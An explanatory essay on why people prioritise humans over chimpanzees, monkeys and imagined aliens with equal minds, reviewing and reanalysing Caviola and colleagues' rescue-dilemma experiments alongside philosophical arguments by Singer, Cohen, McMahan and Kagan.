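# Why people still favor humans over animals, aliens and digital beings described as having equal minds

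## The question and how experiments isolate it

Moral anthropocentrism is the view that humans should get moral priority over other beings, for whatever reason. Most people hold this view, and psychologists have tried to find out why by asking who should get the medicine when a human and a chimpanzee have the same fatal disease and there is only enough for one. The chimpanzee in this scenario can reason, plan, communicate and grieve as well as the human can, and it feels pain just as keenly.

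Someone who answers that either choice is equally right is judging by the two minds, which are the same. Many people pick the human instead, so they must be judging by something else, which the experiments try to identify.

Mental capacity here means abilities such as language, planning, self-awareness, moral judgment and complex emotion. Sentience is the capacity for good or bad experiences, such as pleasure and pain. A mouse has little mental capacity in this sense, but the philosopher Peter Singer (1986) points out in *All Animals Are Equal* that it has an interest in not being tormented, because it would suffer.

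Speciesism means giving a being more or less moral weight because of its species alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, Richard Ryder coined the word while campaigning in Oxford in the 1970s, and Singer popularized it. Both meant it as an accusation, modeled on "racism", but psychologists mostly use it as a description. In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) study whether people weigh species in this way and leave aside whether they are wrong to. A person who puts humans first purely because humans have richer minds is anthropocentric but not speciesist.

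Everyday cases cannot show whether someone favors humans for their species or for their intelligence, because nearly all humans differ from nearly all animals in both. A firefighter who carries out a man before a dog might be going by either one.

Some animals match or exceed babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities in mental capacity, so comparing these groups partly gets around this problem. But Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, note that people may not accept that the minds are comparable, or may assume that the disabled human can suffer more. Some philosophers also think what matters is belonging to a species whose members can usually speak and plan, even if the individual cannot. And because the one choosing in real life is always a human, nobody can tell loyalty to one's own species from a belief that humans matter more whoever is choosing.

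So the experimenters turned to invented beings, as philosophers had done before them. McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice*, imagined a "Superchimp" that is genetically engineered to have the mind of a normal ten-year-old child and then loses its mental powers through brain damage. McMahan asked whether such an animal would be unfortunate, rather than whom to save, but used the same method of changing a being's mind while keeping its species fixed.

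### Three explanations and what they predict

One explanation is that how much an individual counts depends on its own mind. The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that rational beings are persons and ends in themselves, while beings without reason are only things. People who think this way should value a human and a chimpanzee with a human-level mind equally. If the chimpanzee has the better mind, they should prefer it, or still be indifferent if they think everyone past some threshold counts the same.

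The species-typical capacity view ties a being's moral status to the capacities normal for its species. In *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research*, Carl Cohen (1986) grounds rights in the capacity for moral judgment. He answers the objection that comatose and brain-damaged people lack this capacity by saying that it "is not a test to be administered to human beings one by one", and that the kind of being someone is matters instead. John Finnis and T. M. Scanlon have defended related views. Cohen calls himself a speciesist, but he favors humans because of what humans as a kind can do, so under the definition used here his view is about capacity.

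On this view, a brilliant chimpanzee still ranks below a human, because the typical chimpanzee is not brilliant. An alien should rank alongside humans if members of its species typically have human-level minds, even if that alien is severely impaired.

The remaining explanation is species membership itself, which is what Singer thinks lies behind most people's treatment of animals. He also proposes a way of detecting it. A scientist shows bias, he argues, by experimenting on an animal for a purpose that would not, in the scientist's own eyes, justify using a human with equal or lower sentience and awareness. That is very nearly the design of the later experiments. If species membership is what drives people, they should favor the human in every pairing, whatever anyone's mind is like. (They might do so out of loyalty to their own kind or because they think humans simply matter more, and separating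 these takes a rescuer who is not human.)

| Explanation | Human and equally capable chimpanzee | Human and more capable chimpanzee | Human and equally capable alien from a species with human-level minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual capacity | No preference | Chimpanzee, or no preference above a threshold | No preference |
| Species-typical capacity | Human | Human | No preference |
| Species membership | Human | Human | Human |

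The chimpanzee cases can provide evidence that individual capacity isn't the whole explanation, but they can't distinguish between the other two explanations, which predict the same result for every chimpanzee. The alien case is needed to distinguish between those two.

People need not rely on a single principle. Caviola and colleagues expected both species and mental capacity to matter. They wanted to know how much of the preference each accounts for, so they needed to vary the capacities as well as equalize them. If the preference for the human shrinks as the chimpanzee's mental capacity increases, capacity explains part of the preference. Any preference that remains when their capacities are equal will be called the species-membership effect.

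### Adjusting for beliefs

Before these experiments, Caviola, Everett and Faber tried to answer the same question statistically. They built a questionnaire, the Speciesism Scale, with six statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans", each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Scores averaged 3.64 among 1,108 Americans. They were also stable over time, as scores taken four weeks apart in another sample correlated at 0.88.

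They then asked 140 people to divide 100 points between pairs of charities, knowing that $100 of real money would be donated according to the points. Each charity could spare one individual a day of pain and suffering for $10, so each dollar nominally did the same good. Humans got 68 points on average against 32 for animals. Severely mentally disabled humans got 72 against 28 for chimpanzees, and dogs got 69 against 31 for pigs. Participants also rated how intelligent each kind of being was and how capable it was of feeling pain and fear. The researchers presented these ratings as a biology quiz to encourage accuracy.

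The chimpanzee comparison is the most informative of the three. Participants rated chimpanzees as more intelligent than the disabled humans, 67 to 54 on a scale of 100, and rated the two about equal in capacity to suffer. They still sent most of the money to the humans. Individual intelligence cannot explain this preference, but the species-typical view can, and so can a feeling that disabled people are especially vulnerable.

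For the main analysis, the researchers used regression, which estimates how well one measure predicts an outcome after accounting for others. They entered demographics first, then general attitudes such as empathy, then beliefs about intelligence and suffering, and the Speciesism Scale last. The scale still improved the prediction in all three comparisons, adding 17 percentage points of explained variation for humans against animals and 7 points in each of the other two. In a follow-up, 99 students at a British university chose between giving feedback to a homelessness charity and to a group seeking legal rights for chimpanzees. The scale again predicted their choice after similar adjustments.

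In *The Psychology of Speciesism*, a blog post summarizing the work, Caviola calls speciesism by far the strongest explanation of how people behaved. That claim is too strong for the chimpanzee case, where beliefs about minds added 17 points and the speciesism scale added only 7, although the analysis attributes any overlap to the measures entered earlier.

A deeper problem is that the regression measures differences between people. It shows that people with high scores favor humans more than people with low scores who hold similar beliefs. If everyone believed the minds were equal and gave exactly 70 points to the humans, species preference would be universal, but the scale would predict nothing because the allocations would not vary. Some statements on the scale are also rather close to the behavior it is meant to explain, so it is not very surprising that people who say animals always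 count for less give animals less.

The adjustment is also incomplete. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, used simulations to show that this kind of analysis very often produces false positives when the measures are imperfect. A slider rating captures only part of what a person believes about a chimpanzee's mind. The part it misses can still influence the donation, and if that part also correlates with scores on the Speciesism Scale, its influence appears in the regression as an effect of speciesism. The ratings also cover only intelligence, pain and fear, leaving out capacities such as moral judgment, planning and grief.

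Caviola, Everett and Faber say they could not tell whether believing that animals have lesser minds leads people to value them less, or the reverse.

### Fixing the minds by instruction

In experiments that stipulate equality, researchers tell participants that two beings have the same mental capacities. They are trying to set participants' beliefs about those capacities, rather than measure the beliefs participants already hold. In their first study, Caviola and colleagues described a group of humans and chimpanzees with some language, some self-awareness, a basic sense of right and wrong, the ability to make simple plans, and feelings such as grief and guilt. They told participants that a human and a chimpanzee at this level "have the exact same mental capacities", and that all the individuals could feel pain and suffering equally.

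The researchers chose the word "exact" deliberately, because with a softer phrase such as "broadly equivalent", participants could have imagined that humans had some finer ability the average didn't reflect, and favored the human for that reason. The researchers say they do not believe that any group of humans really has the same mind as any group of chimpanzees.

If participants accept the instruction, a remaining preference for the human cannot come from a difference in mental capacity or sentience. Reverse causation is also much less of a concern, because the experimenter sets the capacities and can raise or lower them. Stipulation is therefore the stronger test, but it depends on participants accepting the instruction. In the chimpanzee studies, the researchers had participants rate the minds afterwards to check whether they had accepted it.

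Stipulating equal minds also leaves other differences open. A participant may still picture the human with children at home, or with forty more years to live. Singer addressed the same problem decades earlier when he asked whether a scientist would experiment on a human infant instead of an animal. He made the infant an orphan to exclude the parents' feelings. The species-membership effect is therefore whatever preference for humans remains after the minds are described as equal. Species membership itself is the leading explanation, but other things that people associate with being human could also contribute.

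### The rescue task and its numbers

In the standard task, two individuals urgently need help and the participant can help only one. In the chimpanzee studies, both have a deadly disease and there is medicine for only one. Participants in the first of these studies judged which of the two one should save "from an ethical perspective", so their answers are moral judgments, not predictions of what they would do. Answers are given on a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 usually means definitely the human, 7 means definitely the nonhuman, and 4 means that saving either is equally right or, in some versions, that one should flip a coin.

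The midpoint matters because a person who thought the lives equally valuable would otherwise have to pick one. With only two options, a slight preference would also look the same as a strong one.

Suppose ten people answer 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5, where 4 is neutral and lower numbers favor the human. Then 50% prioritize the human, 40% are neutral and 10% prioritize the nonhuman. The mean is 3.0, one point to the human side of neutral. The average favors the human even though only half of the people do, so a report that gave only one of these results would mislead.

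A mean of 3.0 says nothing about how much people disagree, and for that one needs the standard deviation, which describes how widely the answers spread around their average. For these ten answers it is 1.41. Cohen's d (named after the statistician Jacob Cohen, no relation to the argument about rights) puts the two together by stating a difference in units of standard deviation. For a preference measured from the midpoint, the calculation is:

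d = (4 − 3.0) / 1.41 ≈ 0.71

By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so the invented group's preference counts as fairly strong. But d is also larger when people agree more with each other. If the ten answers had the same mean and half the spread, d would double to 1.41, even though the average preference for saving the human would be unchanged.

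## Choosing between a human and an equally capable chimpanzee

Caviola and colleagues ran two studies in which people chose between a human and a chimpanzee. In the first, they described chimpanzees with abilities that real chimpanzees might conceivably reach. In the second, they described chimpanzees with mental abilities equal to or greater than a human's. Before collecting data for each study, they registered their prediction that people would still favor the human.

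For the first study, researchers recruited 296 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them $0.75 each. Participants needed at least 500 earlier tasks and an approval rate above 96%, so they were practiced survey takers and not a representative sample of the country. The researchers excluded 46 people, mostly for rating the chimpanzees' minds below the humans', which left 250.

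Participants first read about real research showing that some chimpanzees are far more capable than scientists had assumed, and about the possibility that training could improve their abilities further. They then read about an invented project in which scientists bring together chimpanzees and mentally impaired humans to see how they solve puzzles. Some of the humans and some of the chimpanzees have "higher mental capacity", meaning they have some language, make simple plans and have feelings such as grief and guilt. The rest have "lower mental capacity". They communicate and form relationships only in a rudimentary way, have no self-awareness, and cannot judge right from wrong, plan ahead or feel grief. They act mostly on "impulse and instinct".

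The instruction about equal suffering applied to both levels, so even a chimpanzee with no self-awareness could feel as much pain as a human who made plans. Any difference in participants' answers between the levels should therefore come from abilities like planning and moral judgment.

Two species at two levels give four kinds of individual, which can form six pairs. Every participant judged all six in random order. Both individuals in a pair had a lethal disease that was not contagious, so curing one of them would not protect anybody else. Four of the pairs set a human against a chimpanzee:

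| Human's capacity | Chimpanzee's capacity | Favored the human | Either equally right | Favored the chimpanzee | Mean (4 is neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Lower | 85.6% | 13.6% | 0.8% | 1.72 |
| Higher | Higher | 78.0% | 18.8% | 3.2% | 2.05 |
| Lower | Lower | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% | 2.08 |
| Lower | Higher | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% | 2.65 |

When the capacities were equal, only about a fifth of respondents gave the neutral answer expected if people judged by individual capacity. For the pair with higher capacities, the standard deviation was 1.43, so the effect size for the preference for the human was d = (4 − 2.05) / 1.43 ≈ 1.36, which is very large by the usual rule of thumb.

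Even when the choice was between a lower-capacity human and a higher-capacity chimpanzee, two thirds of participants chose the human, almost five times as many as chose the chimpanzee. The chimpanzee in this pairing could make plans, grieve and tell right from wrong, none of which the human could do.

However, participants favored a human more strongly over a lower-capacity chimpanzee than over one with equal capacity (d = 0.33).

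All the humans in this study were impaired, so participants may have felt protective of them, as they may have when dividing money between disabled people and chimpanzees in the earlier charity experiment. But people who want to protect the vulnerable might also favor the more impaired of two humans, and only one participant in 250 did. This counts against the idea that people simply help whoever is worse off, though they may still have a special concern for disabled humans as a group.

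### Chimpanzees with human minds or better

No human or chimpanzee described in the first study had the mind of a typical adult human, so someone could still argue that moral status depends on individual capacities. Following Kant, they might hold that full moral status requires autonomous moral agency, which a chimpanzee with a basic sense of right and wrong does not yet have. They might then treat a chimpanzee with a fully human mind as a human's equal.

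In the second study Caviola and colleagues therefore used three levels of capacity: low (like an animal's), high (like a typical human's) and extraordinary (above any human's). They recruited 308 Americans in the same way, paid them $0.85 each and kept 253. (The paper gives identical age and sex figures for both samples, presumably a copying error.) To make the scenario less outlandish, they first had participants read about actual research on radically enhancing human cognition, the possibility of using the same technology on chimpanzees, and the ethical problems this could cause.

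*Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), a later study of children and adults, describes the more capable chimpanzee in this scenario as having the same level of sentience as the human. Without that detail, people might have thought that an extraordinary mind had more to lose from suffering than an ordinary one, or was less able to suffer.

Two species at three levels of capability give six kinds of individual and fifteen possible pairs. Every participant judged all fifteen. Nine of them paired a human with a chimpanzee, and the researchers sorted these into three groups of three, according to whether the human was more capable, the two were equal or the chimpanzee was more capable. They then averaged each participant's answers within each group.

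When the human and the chimpanzee had equal capacities, 70.0% of participants favored the human, 26.9% were neutral and 3.1% favored the chimpanzee. The mean was 2.50, a large preference for the human (d = 1.07). When the human was more capable, 85.0% favored the human and 1.6% favored the chimpanzee (d = 1.64).

When the chimpanzee was more capable, 53.3% still chose the human, 17.8% were neutral and 28.9% chose the chimpanzee. The mean rose to 3.26, and the preference for the human fell to d = 0.42. One sentence in the paper's discussion mistakenly gives 53.3% as the share choosing the chimpanzee. The same sentence also gives 28.9% for the chimpanzee, and the results table and the mean both indicate that the majority chose the human.

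In the second study, only a bare majority favored the human, a share statistically indistinguishable from half. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that most participants put humans first even against animals with more advanced minds. The first study's 66.0% supports that claim, but the second study provides little support. It does show that the average answer leaned toward the human, because people who favored the human outnumbered those who favored the chimpanzee by nearly two to one.

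The second study averaged each person's answers to the three equal-capacity dilemmas, so someone who answered 4, 4 and 3 averaged 3.67 and counted as favoring the human. In the first study, a single answer of 4 was enough to count as neutral. More people counted as neutral in the second study, even though it was harder to do so.

The preference for an equally capable human was probably weaker in the second study. In the first study, moving both individuals from the lower level to the higher one made almost no difference (the means were 2.08 and 2.05), so the weaker preference probably doesn't come from people caring less about species when both minds are impressive. The story about enhancement may have made people more open to the chimpanzee, or the two samples may have differed. The researchers did not assign people at random to one study or the other, so comparing the studies can't show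 which explanation is right.

Comparisons within the second study are safer because the same people answered every dilemma. The share favoring the human dropped from 70.0% when the two had equal minds to 53.3% when the chimpanzee was more capable. At least one participant in six therefore favored the human at equality but stopped doing so when the chimpanzee had the better mind. These participants weigh both species and mental capacity, so a large enough advantage in capacity can offset their preference for the human.

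Only 26.9% of participants were neutral between a human and an equally capable chimpanzee, so at most that many could have been judging by individual capacity alone. Some of them may have been neutral for other reasons, such as a belief that all lives count the same regardless of mental capacity. People with that belief would also be neutral when the chimpanzee was superior, which limits them to at most 17.8% of participants.

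### How much is species and how much is capacity

Caviola and colleagues do not quantify the two influences, so the split that follows comes from simple arithmetic on their published means.

Suppose that a preference for the human has two parts. The species part, s, always favors the human. The capacity part, c, favors whichever individual has the better mind. The distance of the mean answer from the midpoint of 4 should then be:

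- s + c when the human is more capable
- s when the two are equal
- s − c when the chimpanzee is more capable

In the first study, the two equal pairs had means of 2.08 and 2.05, which lie 1.92 and 1.95 points from the midpoint. The species part is therefore about 1.9 points. The mean was 2.28 points from the midpoint when the human was more capable and 1.35 when the chimpanzee was. Between these two cases the capacity advantage changes sides, so the difference contains c twice and needs halving:

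c = (2.28 − 1.35) / 2 ≈ 0.5

In the second study, the species part is 4 − 2.50 = 1.5 points. The distances for the unequal pairs were 1.99 and 0.74, so the capacity part is (1.99 − 0.74) / 2 ≈ 0.6 points.

| | Species part | Capacity part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study (impaired humans) | 1.9 | 0.5 | about 4 to 1 |
| Second study (up to extraordinary minds) | 1.5 | 0.6 | about 2.4 to 1 |

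The model fits only roughly, because in both studies giving the chimpanzee a better mind changed people's answers more than giving the human one did. This may be because people who already strongly favor the human have little room left on the scale to show a stronger preference.

In the first study, species had four times as large an effect as mental capacity, but that ratio depends on how large a capacity gap the experimenters chose. These studies compared only two species, humans and chimpanzees, whereas the gap in capacity could have been any size. If the researchers had compared a chimpanzee with a human who was very slightly better at puzzles, the effect of capacity would have been close to zero and species would have looked hundreds of times more important. A wider gap would probably have lowered the ratio.

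A survey of house buyers could have the same problem. Whether buyers care more about a garden or extra floor space depends on whether the extra space is a cupboard or a whole story. If the survey offered only cupboards, the garden would appear to decide their choice.

The drop from 4:1 to 2.4:1 also doesn't show exactly how much a bigger gap matters, because nobody measured the levels in a common unit. The first study's gap was between two kinds of impaired mind. In the second, some gaps were one step wide, such as human-level to extraordinary, and one ran from animal-level to extraordinary.

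Caviola and colleagues write that species membership "trumps" mental capacity, though they accept that the relative strength of the factors remains unclear. "Trumps" is a fair description of the averages, since no capacity gap they report was enough to tip the mean toward the chimpanzee. But the widest gap may have come closer to doing so than it appears, because the average of 3.26 combines the dilemma between an extraordinary chimpanzee and an animal-level human with two dilemmas where the gap was smaller. Participants could have been neutral in the extreme case, or even preferred the chimpanzee, without the average showing it. People answered the three dilemmas very consistently, but this mainly shows that those who leaned toward the chimpanzee in one tended to do so in the others, and the typical answer could still have shifted as the gap widened.

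The study's design may also explain part of the effect of mental capacity. By the tenth dilemma, participants have repeatedly seen the same two species with only their mental capacities changed, and might reasonably guess that these are supposed to matter. The researchers say they cannot rule out that people gave the answers they thought socially desirable. This could have reduced the effect, since few people would want to defend choosing an ape over a disabled human.

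The part of the preference due to species membership does not depend on the capacity gap, because it is measured from the pairs with equal minds. It is 1.5 to 1.9 scale points, which is large when the strongest possible preference is 3.

The species part could reflect the species-typical capacity view, which also favors the human in every one of these pairs and so would be counted in that part. The capacity part is harder to reconcile with that view, because on a strict version of it, an individual's own abilities should make no difference.

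### Two humans, or two chimpanzees

The remaining dilemmas were between members of the same species with different levels of capacity. They show how much people care about capacity when it is the only difference.

| Pair | Favored the more capable | Either equally right | Favored the less capable | Mean (4 is neutral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans, first study | 32.4% | 67.2% | 0.4% | 3.24 |
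| Two chimpanzees, first study | 48.0% | 51.2% | 0.8% | 2.89 |
| Two humans, second study | 51.4% | 47.4% | 1.2% | 3.16 |
| Two chimpanzees, second study | 61.7% | 37.1% | 1.2% | 2.80 |

In the first study, only a fifth of participants were neutral about whether to save a human or a chimpanzee with an identical mind, compared with two thirds when the choice was between a human with some language and self-awareness and a human with neither. For many people, then, a difference in species was a better reason to save one over the other than a difference in ability.

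Almost all of those who took a side favored the more capable individual, and they did so more readily for chimpanzees than for humans. The means differ by 0.35 points in the first study and 0.36 in the second. Differences this consistent would be very unlikely to arise by chance in samples of this size.

The preference for the individual with the better mind was larger in these dilemmas than the capacity part calculated above. In the first study, it was 0.76 points when both individuals were human and 1.11 when both were chimpanzees, compared with about 0.5 when they came from different species. So capacity seems to act partly as a tiebreaker, with more influence when both individuals belong to the same species. This is another reason to treat the split into two parts as an approximation.

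Caviola and colleagues suggest that giving more weight to mental capacity in chimpanzees than in humans is a kind of speciesism. If a lack of self-awareness weakens a chimpanzee's claim to the medicine, it should weaken a human's claim equally, so a person who applies this rule mainly to animals is basing that choice on species. Scores on their Speciesism Scale fit this interpretation. In the first study, people with higher scores were more inclined to save the more capable of two chimpanzees, but no more inclined to save the more capable of two humans.

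Caviola's earlier doctoral thesis, *How we value animals*, put the point more strongly than the paper, describing mental capacity as a principle that people apply to animals but not to humans. That overstates the results of these two studies, in which people applied the principle to both species, but more strongly to chimpanzees. A third of participants in one study and half in the other favored the more capable human, and the average preference was at least medium-sized (d = 0.63 and 0.74).

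A less damning explanation is that most people have learned not to rank human beings by intelligence, especially when some of them are disabled, and no similar rule covers chimpanzees. A participant might think that ability matters equally in both species but refuse to say that it matters when comparing two people.

The dilemmas between a human and a chimpanzee can test, again using only the published means, whether a gain in ability adds more to a chimpanzee's standing than to a human's. If it does, raising both individuals from the lower level to the higher one should help the chimpanzee catch up. Based on the answers to dilemmas between two humans and between two chimpanzees, the mean should have moved about a third of a point toward neutral. Instead, it moved 0.03 points away from neutral, from 2.08 to 2.05. Raising only the human's level shifted the answers by 0.48 points on average,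 and raising only the chimpanzee's shifted them by 0.45.

When people chose between a human and a chimpanzee, they gave the human's abilities as much weight as the chimpanzee's. They weighted human and chimpanzee abilities differently only when choosing between two members of the same species. This pattern fits a reluctance to rank humans against each other better than a general tendency to care about minds only in animals. However, this interpretation rests on comparing averages from a single study, and the paper does not test it.

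The later study of children and adults did not clearly reproduce the asymmetry. Caviola and colleagues used monkeys in that study, and participants could save the smarter individual (scored 1), save the less smart one (−1) or say they could not decide (0). American adults averaged 0.50 when choosing between two people and 0.52 when choosing between two monkeys, while Spanish adults averaged 0.37 and 0.48. The researchers found no clear difference between the species and called their earlier evidence weak.

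The difference seems to deserve a little more weight, since it appeared in both of the chimpanzee studies. The later samples were much smaller, with 64 American and 91 Spanish adults, and their three-point scale was less sensitive than the earlier seven-point one. A gap of 0.35 on the seven-point scale corresponds to about 0.12 on the three-point scale. The gap was 0.11 among the Spanish adults and almost zero among the Americans.

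## Imagined alien species, and rescuers who are not human

The chimpanzee studies could not tell the species-typical capacity view apart from a plain preference for humans, because that requires a nonhuman species whose typical member thinks as well as a typical human.

Participants know too much about chimpanzees to believe that the typical chimpanzee follows politics. Caviola and colleagues therefore invented an alien species, the Atlans, inspired by an earlier experiment by the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery. Because participants know nothing about life on other planets, the researchers expected them to find it more credible that a whole alien species has advanced minds.

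The researchers recruited 614 Americans through Mechanical Turk, paid them $0.72 each and excluded 55 who failed a comprehension check, leaving 559. Each participant read about only one nonhuman species. Of the 559, 187 read about Atlans whose typical member has an advanced mind, with complex language, culture and politics. Another 181 read about Atlans whose typical member has a basic mind, and 191 read about monkeys.

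Every version also included a few exceptional individuals. In the advanced alien species, some Atlans were severely mentally disabled and had minds comparable to a typical monkey's. In the basic alien species and among the monkeys, some individuals had minds as advanced as a typical human's. So an Atlan with a basic mind was an ordinary member of its species in one version and a disabled member of an advanced species in the other. Because these two Atlans have the same minds, any difference in how people treat them must come from what is typical of the species.

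Someone who judges individuals by the capacity typical of their species should be neutral between a human and any Atlan from the advanced species, but should favor the human over any Atlan from the basic species, even an exceptionally clever one.

Participants answered on the same 7-point scale as before, except that 4 now meant flipping a coin. The researchers dropped the medicine from the story and spoke more generally of saving a life, treating an illness or relieving pain. Each person judged four pairs of a human and a nonhuman, and the researchers averaged the four answers:

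| Nonhuman species | Favored the human | Neutral | Favored the nonhuman | Preference for the human (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 85.3% | 8.4% | 6.3% | 1.51 |
| Aliens, typically basic | 60.2% | 32.0% | 7.7% | 0.80 |
| Aliens, typically advanced | 55.1% | 36.4% | 8.6% | 0.65 |

The average answer favored the human in all three groups. For aliens from the advanced species, though, the share favoring the human was only slightly above half, and the difference from half was not statistically significant.

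The neutral column includes both people who wanted to flip a coin every time and people who may have gone strictly by individual minds. The human has the better mind in one of the four pairs, and the nonhuman does in another. Someone who went strictly by individual minds could therefore answer 4, 4, 1 and 7, which averages 4 and counts as neutral.

### The typical mind of the species made little difference

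The averages for the separate pairs are more informative:

| Pair | Aliens, typically advanced | Aliens, typically basic | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic human, basic nonhuman | 3.02 | 2.77 | 1.86 |
| Advanced human, advanced nonhuman | 3.09 | 2.94 | 2.06 |
| Advanced human, basic nonhuman | 2.73 | 2.43 | 1.81 |
| Basic human, advanced nonhuman | 4.03 | 3.88 | 2.80 |

When a human and an Atlan from the advanced species had equal minds, the averages were 3.02 and 3.09, almost a full point to the human side of the neutral point, 4. The species-typical view predicts 4 in these cases. It also predicts 4 when an advanced human is compared with a disabled Atlan, because the Atlan's species is as capable as ours, but the average there was 2.73.

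The predictions fail for the basic species too. An exceptionally clever Atlan from that species should lose to a human of any ability, yet against a basic human it averaged 3.88, which is close to neutral. And although monkeys and basic Atlans have similarly modest typical minds, people favored humans far more strongly over the monkeys. (Caviola and colleagues suspected a bias against animals as such and ran a further study to look for it.)

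The comparison between the two alien species is less conclusive. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between them in any dilemma and concluded that typical capacity made no difference. But they had predicted this null result, and a study with too few participants can miss a real difference. In all four pairs, people were slightly kinder to the aliens from the advanced species, as the species-typical view predicts. The gap averages about 0.2 points. The published effect sizes imply a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from just below zero to just under half a point.

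Typical capacity may therefore have a small influence. It cannot be the main reason people favor humans, because people still favored humans by about 0.8 points when the typical capacities were the same.

One weakness of the study is that the researchers checked only whether participants had understood the mind of a typical member of the species, whereas in the chimpanzee studies they had asked about every kind of individual. Some participants may have assumed, for example, that a disabled Atlan was still slightly less intelligent than a disabled human.

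### When the alien has the better mind

When the choice was between a basic human and an advanced Atlan from the advanced species, people on average showed practically no preference (mean = 4.03, d = 0.01), although the researchers had predicted that they would always put humans first.

Many participants favored the human or the alien, although the paper describes this result as the average participant flipping a coin. The standard deviation was 2.04 on a 7-point scale. With an average near the midpoint, that much spread means at least 46% of participants took a side. The real share was probably higher, because that minimum assumes everyone who took a side chose 1 or 7. Some people would save the human despite the weaker mind, others would save the alien because of the stronger one, and the two groups happened to balance.

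The arithmetic that split the preference into a species part and a capacity part in the chimpanzee studies also works here.

| Nonhuman species | Species part | Capacity part | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys | 2.04 | 0.50 | about 4 to 1 |
| Aliens, typically basic | 1.15 | 0.73 | about 1.6 to 1 |
| Aliens, typically advanced | 0.95 | 0.65 | about 1.5 to 1 |

The figures for monkeys nearly match those for chimpanzees in the first study (1.9 and 0.5). For aliens, the species part is only about half as large. The ratio depends on how wide a capacity gap the researchers chose, but the groups can be compared fairly because the gap was the same for all three. Caviola and colleagues write of this study that species has a much stronger influence than individual capacity, which is true for the monkeys but overstated for the aliens.

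Participants also chose between two members of the same species. They favored the more capable one least when both were human, by about 0.7 points, compared with 0.96 for advanced aliens, 1.17 for basic aliens and 1.45 for monkeys. The similar pattern in the chimpanzee studies could have arisen because people are especially harsh toward animals. But here the preference was also stronger between aliens than between humans, so a reluctance to rank humans against each other probably explains at least part of the pattern.

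### What the alien results leave open in ethics

These results count against a theory of why ordinary people put humans first. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not directly show that the species-typical view is wrong as an ethical position. Cohen, Finnis and Scanlon offered it as a reason to treat severely disabled people as full members of the moral community, and it could be a good reason even if hardly anyone had it in mind. The results are a problem only for philosophers who say the view describes what most people already believe.

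The ethical case against the view has to rest on argument. McMahan (2005), in *Our Fellow Creatures*, calls it the "nature-of-the-kind argument" and objects that a trait does not become part of every member's nature just because most members have it. If someone can be human without being able to reason, then that ability is not essential to being human, and it is hard to see why a person who lacks it should have it "by nature".

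McMahan suspects that the argument appeals to people because it usually raises somebody's status. To consider a case where it lowers someone's status, he supposes that the doctrine of original sin is true, but that God has left the sin out of one woman. She lives in a non-Christian society and has never heard of Jesus. If God should treat individuals according to the nature of their kind, God should send her to Hell with everyone else whom Jesus has not saved. McMahan thinks most people would expect a just God to consider whether she is actually sinful.

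The clever Atlan from a basic species is in a similar position, since its relatives' limitations would count against it under the species-typical view. Participants gave it a good deal of credit for its own mind. Against a basic human, it averaged 3.88, while an ordinary member of its species averaged 2.77. A survey cannot settle whether participants were right to give it that credit.

Philosophers also make factual claims about what people believe, which experiments can test. McMahan expected most people to grant a self-conscious, autonomous animal a higher status than other animals, perhaps one comparable to a human person's. The monkey results support the first part of his prediction. On average, people clearly favored an advanced monkey over a basic one, but they also favored a basic human over an advanced monkey.

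The philosopher Shelly Kagan goes further, arguing that most people are not speciesists at all. According to *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, a Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics blog post about one of his lectures, his main example was Superman, who is an alien, yet nobody thinks he matters less because of it. Kagan concludes that people are "personists", who give higher status to persons, meaning rational, self-aware beings. One reader commented that Superman looks and behaves almost exactly like a human, so sympathy for him reveals little about attitudes to other species.

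In *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, Jaquet (2025) uses the Atlan study as evidence against Kagan. If Kagan were right, people would toss a coin between a human and an alien with a human-like mind, but only about a third did, and over half chose the human. Those percentages include pairs in which one or both individuals were disabled, so they do not measure exactly the choice Jaquet describes. The conclusion still holds, because the average for an advanced human against an equally advanced Atlan (3.09) also favored the human.

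Kagan's full theory also covers anyone who could have been a person, including many humans with severe disabilities. A disabled Atlan from the advanced species could presumably have been a person too, but people favored a disabled human over it.

### Two ways of putting humans first

Someone who favors a human over an equally capable alien might be a species-relativist, who thinks that members of every species should put their own species first, so an alien should save the alien. Or they might be a pro-human absolutist, who thinks that humans matter more whoever is choosing, so even an alien should save the human. Under both views, a human rescuer should save the human. The research up to this point had used only human rescuers, so the results could not distinguish the two views.

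McMahan makes the same distinction by imagining Martians who can act morally and have to decide how to treat severely disabled humans. If these humans have a high moral status in their own right, the Martians must respect it just as people must. If people owe them special care only because both belong to the same species, the Martians have no such duty, except perhaps the indirect kind that people have toward other people's pets.

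Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, defended something close to species-relativism. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, explain that Williams thought human beings are important to human beings, and did not believe in a cosmic point of view from which they are important. Learning that there are humans in a burning building is alone enough to make people attempt a rescue, and Williams thought they needed no deeper justification.

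Caviola and colleagues compare species-relativism to loyalty within a family. Parents can put their own children first without thinking their children are worth more than anyone else's, and they expect other parents to do the same. Similarly, an American can say "America first" and accept that a French person will say "France first". Pro-human absolutism is more like American exceptionalism, the belief that one nation is superior to all others.

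In any rescue experiment, a person could save the human every time and still believe that the alien's life is worth exactly as much, just as a father who rescues his daughter makes no claim about the worth of the girl next to her.

It also affects whether the preference is a prejudice. Pugh and colleagues note that common-sense morality allows someone to save a drowning brother before two strangers, but not to save one stranger before two others because of a shared race. Species might be more like family or more like race. McMahan puts it close to race, because belonging to the same species is a purely biological relation, without personal closeness or shared values. Caviola and colleagues are more lenient and think partiality toward one's group can arguably justify some priority for humans, but that absolutism "clearly seems like a bias".

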